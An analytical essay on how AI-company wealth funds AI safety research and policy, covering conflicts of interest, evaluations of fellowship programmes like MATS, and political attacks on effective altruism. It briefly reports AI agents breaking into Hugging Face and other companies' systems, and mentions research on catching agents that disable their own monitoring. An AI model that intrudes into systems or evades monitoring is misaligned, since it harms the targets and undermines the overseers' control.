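Reich's figure is probably too low for money that owners have already promised to charity, because it seems to describe giving out of a person's whole wealth. He also thought spending could be faster, because someone who expects AGI within ten years, and abundance after it, has little reason to save. Berger thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption" but stressed that the total depends on the value of two volatile companies.

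Donors can also get the tax benefit long before a charity gets any money. Many will use a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend gifts to charities. They can deduct their contribution at once, but the law sets no deadline for passing it on, and the firms that manage the accounts earn fees while the money stays there. Reich called these funds a scandal. Berger was less worried because they pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich replied that some accounts sit untouched for decades despite that average.

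An employee who pledged shares worth $10 million in 2025, for example, may be unable to transfer them until spring 2027, and the price could halve before then. If the price holds, she might put the shares in a donor-advised fund and give away 20% in the first year. A nonprofit that receives that $2 million may spend it over two years, in which case the pledge would pay for about $1 million of work in 2027.

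Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, would not rely on Ransohoff's numbers, given donors' record on earlier promises such as the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. But expected money can change budgets before it arrives. Reid (2026) explained in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for those years partly because they expect far more funding from other donors.

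### Can people paid with AI shares criticise AI companies?

A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price reduces the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion, nearly twice what known funders gave to AI safety in 2025. A safety group's finding that alarmed investors could therefore cost the group's future donors far more than the group's own budget, and its staff can notice this without anyone threatening them.

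Kathleen Stock (2026), a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, argued in *Effective Altruism's big payday* that the movement's ethics make such conflicts worse because utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that what benefits them is good for everyone. She mentioned a former employee who remembered an interviewer at Anthropic asking whether he would give two-thirds of his equity to charity. He was unsure whether the job depended on his answer. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objected that effective altruists assume they know best where their money should go. He also did not believe Dario and Daniela Amodei when they played down their ties to the movement, because it had played a part in their friendships and in Daniela's marriage.

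Stock's general point is sound, and giving the money away only partly answers it. A founder who gives up 80% of a fortune has less to gain personally from taking risks. But someone who plans to save lives with every dollar may feel a moral duty to keep the share price high, and Bankman-Fried reasoned similarly about money. This is no reason to suspect Anthropic's founders of dishonesty, but their generosity is not evidence that they will judge well when to stop.

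Some employees say the shares hardly affect their decisions. In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, one Anthropic employee wrote that he had never noticed his equity influencing him when he argued for something that would cost the company money. Another reader pointed out that people are often unaware of what influences them. A third suggested that having all one's friends and colleagues believe the same thing probably distorts judgement more than shares do. If so, a rule about shares would remove only part of the bias.

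Some evidence also suggests that shareholders will fund criticism of their own companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and has long funded MIRI, which wants governments to stop all the leading companies, including Anthropic. His stated priorities for grants include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving eight months earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

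Redwood's case is reassuring about outside expertise, but OpenAI invited the investigators, and it competes with Anthropic, whose employees are likely to become Coefficient Giving's donors. An investigation that Anthropic did not welcome would be a harder test. Even several such investigations would not show how many others researchers decided against, because they seldom announce those decisions.

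Berger told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he expects well under half of the new money to follow advice from organisations like his own. Still, his organisation has close links to Anthropic. The Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* lists what appear to be its five directors, including Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and Divesh Makan, a partner at ICONIQ, which led Anthropic's $13 billion round.

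### Giving shares away or refusing the money

Funders have tried several ways to limit these conflicts, the simplest of which is disclosure. Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might affect their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Disclosure let colleagues take a conflict into account or assign the grant to another investigator, but it did not remove the conflict.

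On October 22, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a stricter rule for the shares it sometimes buys in AI and biosecurity companies whose products might reduce risks. By default, it and Good Ventures will now donate those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither funder has a financial interest in companies that their policy grants could affect. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The Against Malaria Foundation also announced the arrangement, in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

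This is a good choice of recipient, because a charity that hands out mosquito nets has no say in AI policy. Good Ventures still has a faint interest in the shares, because it already pays for many nets and may need to spend less on them if the shares do well. The rule covers investments that Coefficient Giving makes, but not future gifts from people who own Anthropic shares.

Moskovitz and Tuna had already moved their personal stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it, according to a spokesperson whom Pollard cites. The couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it still holds the shares, who controls it or whether it will fund AI safety work. If it does, a higher share price still helps causes the couple care about without making them richer.

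Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its funding. This would protect it well if it starts a programme it is considering on overseeing AI companies. But the rule, as Manifund describes it, does not exclude outside investors who own shares in AI companies.

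| Safeguard | Interest it removes | Interest that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by grant staff | None, but colleagues know about it | Friendships and finances |
| Donating shares to the Against Malaria Foundation | The funder's direct financial gain | Lower future costs for nets, and future donors' shares |
| Moving the Anthropic stake to a nonprofit | The couple's personal profit | Possible gain for their causes |
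| Refusing company and staff money | Dependence on those donors | Outside investors' shares, and social ties |

Astralis has the strongest rule of the four but also gives up the most, because it refuses what may be the largest new source of money for AI safety. If every funder did the same, fewer people would be able to check the companies. It makes more sense for some funders to refuse the money, so that they can support the most sensitive investigations, while others accept it on conditions. For example, donors could sell their shares soon after the restrictions end and let someone else choose the grantees. They could also fund several years of work at once, since a researcher who already has the money can publish bad news about a donor's company without losing next year's salary.

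## What the funding did to research and policy

No one can observe what AI safety would be like today if these donors had spent their money elsewhere. The things they paid for, such as researchers trained, papers published and staff placed in government, are easy to count. Often a grant plausibly caused something, because the timing fits or the people involved believe it did. But measuring an effect requires a comparison with similar people or projects that did not get the money, and almost nobody in the field has made one.

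### MATS and its alumni

MATS, the training programme that began with five fellows, is one of Coefficient Giving's main examples of a successful small early grant. Its *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for that cohort, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 and 100. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, so it can now train over 300 people annually.

Berger wrote in his annual letter that over 80% of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. He also disclosed that his wife had joined the MATS staff. The figure comes from MATS, which has published several versions of it:

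| Alumni counted | Share working in AI safety |
|---|---|
| Respondents to a survey in 2024 | 78% |
| Those who graduated before 2025 | 80% |
| Those who graduated before 2026 | 75% |

The 80% figure appears in a MATS recruitment notice, and the 75% figure was on the MATS website in late November 2026. The second figure may be lower because people who graduated in 2025 have had less time to find work, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the programme has got worse. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed fellows who had stayed on for extra months. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had found no job.

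In the 2024 survey, 72 people replied, or 46% of MATS alumni at the time, and about 56 of them worked on AI safety. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 or so worked on AI safety, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS was also looking up where each former fellow worked, which should narrow that range.

Even an accurate figure would partly measure the donors' own spending, because more alumni will have positions if donors fund more of those positions. The 78% included 29% who were doing independent research, and philanthropists pay for many independent researchers and many nonprofit jobs.

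The figure also doesn't measure how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026, according to MATS, so those who got in would probably have done well elsewhere. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come without any stipend, and people that keen may well have found another way into the field. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and asked how the programme had helped. Of the 123 who responded, 32 mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS treats that survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful alumni are more likely to fill it in.

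In 2024, 78% of former fellows said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but the combined figure doesn't show how many said "probably". The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, the safety group he leads, would not exist without MATS. If he is right, that one organisation could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, and an average across fellows would not show that.

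### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in policy jobs. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, advertised that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or explain how it got the number. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, estimates that donors have put at least $70 million into such programmes.

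A fellowship placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer could not have hired someone equally good. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows end up in AI safety jobs. If 50 of them would have done so anyway, and employers could have filled 15 of the other 30 posts just as well, the programme has added 15 people to the field. For junior posts, employers may often have equally good candidates to choose from. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships in 2026, in a field that is mainly short of senior mentors and experienced managers.

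The organisers of an introductory course on AI safety tried to address the first condition. They traced 342 people who had taken the course in 2022 and found that the number working roughly full-time on AI safety had risen from 18 to 123. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted such a career when they applied. The organisers thought that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course. The course therefore brought between 6% and 31% of its students into the field, depending on how many of the 85 are counted as entering because of it.

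Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Most programmes already score their applicants, and someone who scores 7.1 is probably no more talented than someone who scores 6.9. If, say, 70% of those just above the line and 55% of those just below it were working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme would probably have caused much of the gap. With only 30 people on each side, chance could easily produce a difference that large, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

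Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner. Another reader had suggested admitting one cohort by lottery, and Kidd objected that this would waste the time of volunteer mentors when AGI may be only a few years away. His objection has some force against a lottery, but it doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's design, which uses people who have already applied. Someone who selects students for a similar programme raised a better objection. He thought the three best participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that a comparison at the cut-off would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

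Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results. He would like to see a "GiveWell for AI safety", but thinks MATS could not fund one without a conflict of interest. The public evidence so far supports the claim that these programmes choose able people who mostly stay in the field, but not any particular estimate of how many people they added to it.

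### Money and research rarely moved together

If donors had steered AI safety research, one would expect more papers on a subject after they funded it. A dataset compiled in 2026 allows a rough test. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, each with a date, a source and one of 18 research directions. The compiler also used keyword searches to count the papers published each year in 23 directions. The itemised grants total $764 million.

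The number of papers on a topic was usually out of proportion to its funding. Interpretability received about $1 million in itemised grants, but papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. This was about 37 times as much research as would be expected from the grants at the field's average number of papers per dollar. Papers on training models with human feedback grew from 25 to 1,777 over the same years, after the method had become a standard way to make commercial models useful. Governance had fewer papers than would be expected from its funding.

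The mismatch is partly due to gaps in the dataset. It contains 79 grants, whereas Coefficient Giving made more than 200 in technical AI safety in 2025 alone. It also omits what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies spend on their own interpretability teams, which have produced much of the best-known work. The dataset shows government funding overtaking philanthropic funding around 2023, but it counts announced government budgets in full and has no 2025 total for the largest philanthropic funder. It is still useful evidence that a few donors did not decide what everyone studied. Companies had their own reasons to develop human feedback and interpretability methods, and would probably have done so without grants.

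Donors have a better claim to credit for AI control research. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $25 million between 2021 and 2023, before many other people were writing about AI control, and by 2023 Redwood had a formal research agenda on it. Berger told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He was judging his own organisation's grants, but it is hard to name anyone else who would have paid in 2021, when governments had no AI safety institutes. Companies would presumably have started this research once they had agents to monitor, though perhaps only after something went wrong.

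Donors may pay for research on topics that other people choose. At the start of the MATS summer programme, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects to a large group of fellows, who rank the ones they like. These fellows often go on to work for the same organisations. Charitable money therefore helps to train people on questions that interest company researchers. This may be a sensible way to get useful research, but it also makes newcomers less likely to take up work that no company wants.

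Ahmed and colleagues describe a less direct influence in their ethnographic study. Donors have paid for many of the courses, forums, forecasting projects and prizes through which newcomers learn which questions matter and what a good answer looks like. A student might read about superintelligence on a funded course, find a mentor who took the same course, and apply to a grantmaker who knows the mentor. All three could be sincere, but they would have few chances to meet a well-informed sceptic.

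The study is good evidence of how shared assumptions spread, but it doesn't compare AI safety with other young fields, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually uniform. People in the field also disagree about basic matters. Kidd mentioned a serious dispute over whether training on human feedback, one of the field's most successful inventions, has been good or bad for safety.

### Policy fellowships and think tanks

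Open Philanthropy also spent heavily in Washington. In 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises officials on AI and computer chips. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first class of Horizon fellows, whom Horizon pays to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon drew wide attention to these arrangements in October 2023. He found Horizon fellows in Senate offices working on AI bills, and in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. His sources worried that the network was pushing Congress towards remote catastrophes and away from problems such as bias and misinformation. Some also thought strict licensing rules would help the leading AI companies, several of which had ties to the same donors. Horizon replied that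 it was independent of its funders and did not promote a policy agenda.

The grants and placements are documented, but the investigation did not identify a vote or a clause that changed because of a fellow, and Horizon is among the programmes that have published no comparison group. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has also placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, and in December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to pay for some of its AI fellows. This makes Horizon less unusual, but the concern remains because few congressional staff understood AI in 2023, and a fellow who did could have a good deal of influence without anyone giving instructions.

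Bordelon's other report that December was about the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND staff had helped the Biden administration draft its executive order on AI, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. RAND said it gives officials its best analysis regardless of who pays for it.

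This is the best-documented case of the money influencing national policy. The order might have contained a similar rule without RAND, however, because the White House was already worried about powerful models and consulted many people. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number of operations as its threshold for a "frontier model" in its 2025 AI safety law. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a stricter bill that several donor-funded groups had backed.

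### The objection of Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres think this funding has done damage. They object to the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies. Mathur (2026) explains in *P(doom)* that they trace these ideologies to the same traditions and assumptions. Gebru and Torres also argue that the bundle draws money and attention to speculative dangers while AI is already harming people.

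Some documents support their charge about ideology. In the 1990s Bostrom sent a racist message to a mailing list for extropians, one of the futurist groups in the bundle, and he apologised when it resurfaced in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that less intelligent people might have more children, though he expected technology to make these pressures irrelevant long before they had any effect. Bostrom's institute was central to the early field, so critics can fairly ask what else its members assumed.

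An idea's origins do not determine whether it is true or what a grant pays for. A method for catching an AI agent that disables its own monitoring works equally well regardless of what its inventor's friends once believed. Origins matter more for grants that depend on a picture of the ideal future, because a funder's view of which lives are worth creating could affect the decision.

Critics are also right that the people who set these priorities are unrepresentative. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 68.8% were men, 75% were white and the average age was 32.4. Such a group could easily overlook harms that mostly fall on other people. But much of the movement's money goes to some of the world's poorest people, which suggests that its members don't only notice dangers to themselves.

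In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. However, the experiments tested only brief exposure to headlines, and respondents did not have to choose which risks to address, as a legislator with time for one AI bill a year does.

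There is little sign that AI safety donors took money away from work on the technology's present harms. If Moskovitz and Tuna had not funded AI safety, they would probably have given the money to their other large causes, global health and farm animal welfare, rather than to research on problems such as biased hiring software. Other foundations do fund work on present harms. In October 2025, ten of them, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years for AI that serves the public. That is about $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what known funders gave to AI safety in 2025. The imbalance that Gebru and Torres complain about is therefore real, but it mostly reflects how rich the AI safety donors are.

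The objection is better supported in the case of government institutions. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An agency with a fixed staff has to choose what to work on, but it was ministers who chose to focus this one on severe dangers, at a time when they wanted to emphasise national security and economic growth.

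Some of the dangers have also become less speculative. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, and Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk then called for slower development. The break-ins were examples of AI systems causing harm their makers had not intended, which is what the early grants were meant to study, though they were nothing like human extinction.

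Torres has since become harsher, and in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) describes effective altruism as a dangerous cult and Anthropic as "basically an EA organization". The response to Thomas-Walters's audit is some evidence against the cult description, since a cult would be unlikely to welcome an outsider's criticism. The audit appeared on the movement's own forum, where many readers welcomed it and one called the lack of evaluation close to neglectful.

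### The White House turns on effective altruism

Until recently most critics of effective altruism were academics and journalists, but that changed as the Trump administration tried to prevent new regulation of AI. David Sacks, who served as the president's AI adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations that were linked to the movement and wanted tougher rules. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies asked for AI development to slow down, and Trump called fears about AI a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" the same week. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused them of trying to force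 the military into submission.

Later that month, a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers circulated in the White House. The adviser blamed effective altruism for building "the AI-doom pipeline", accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and named Dario and Daniela Amodei as builders of the network.

Some of this is documented. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, which show that donors with roots in effective altruism paid for much of the AI safety field and also fund work on shrimp welfare. Longtermist philosophers have argued in print that future people matter more to some decisions than people now alive. Dario Amodei's early connection is also on record in a 2010 guest post he wrote for GiveWell's blog, which Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, found and Olson quotes.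 In it Amodei judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Anyone choosing between a charity that mainly saves babies and one that mainly saves adults has to make a judgement of this kind, and many donors do so without stating it, though the remark sounds callous out of context.

Other charges go beyond the evidence. The memo lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but does not directly tie Amodei to any of them. Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists. Their past ties make this a little hard to accept in full, but do not prove that the movement directs the company. The charge about foreigners describes a real disagreement in hostile terms. Effective altruists do count a Kenyan child's life as equal to an American's, and would call that a principle.

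The claim that worry about AI is a hoax spread by a small sect has the least support. Forlini mentions a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and few of them can have got this idea from an obscure philosophical movement. Discrediting effective altruists is therefore unlikely to make the worry go away, though the poll can't show that the worry is justified.

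Gyauch-Lewis (2026) makes the left's version of the attack in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the hoarding of wealth and the oligarchy they wanted. Grant records cannot confirm this claim about motives. It fits Bankman-Fried, who used charity to explain why he needed to be so rich, better than it fits Moskovitz and Tuna, who are trying to give their fortune away.

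These attacks have made the label a liability. Berger told Smith that it has "a lot of baggage", although he still believes in using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible. White House officials advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, as one told Curi and Caputo, Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. A think tank that wants to influence this administration now has a practical reason to avoid money from effective altruists, even if it agrees with their arguments.

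### Political donations by AI company employees

Employees of AI companies have donated their own money in the political fight over AI regulation. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who defended states' right to pass AI safety laws, ran in a congressional primary in June 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted him to lose. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. Anthropic's employees and executives largely agreed on which side to back.

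American campaigns have to disclose larger donors and their employers, so these gifts are better documented than most of the influence that critics allege. The records do not include donors' reasons for giving. An Anthropic employee might support regulation out of conviction or loyalty, or because rules could hurt competitors more than Anthropic. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the OpenAI employees, who opposed their own president and supported laws that would bind their employer. They could have been effective altruists, or people who had worked closely with the technology and wanted it regulated.

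Opponents of the kind of state AI laws Bores supports have more money. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes such laws and started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. That is probably several hundred times as much as one of the larger gifts from an OpenAI employee.
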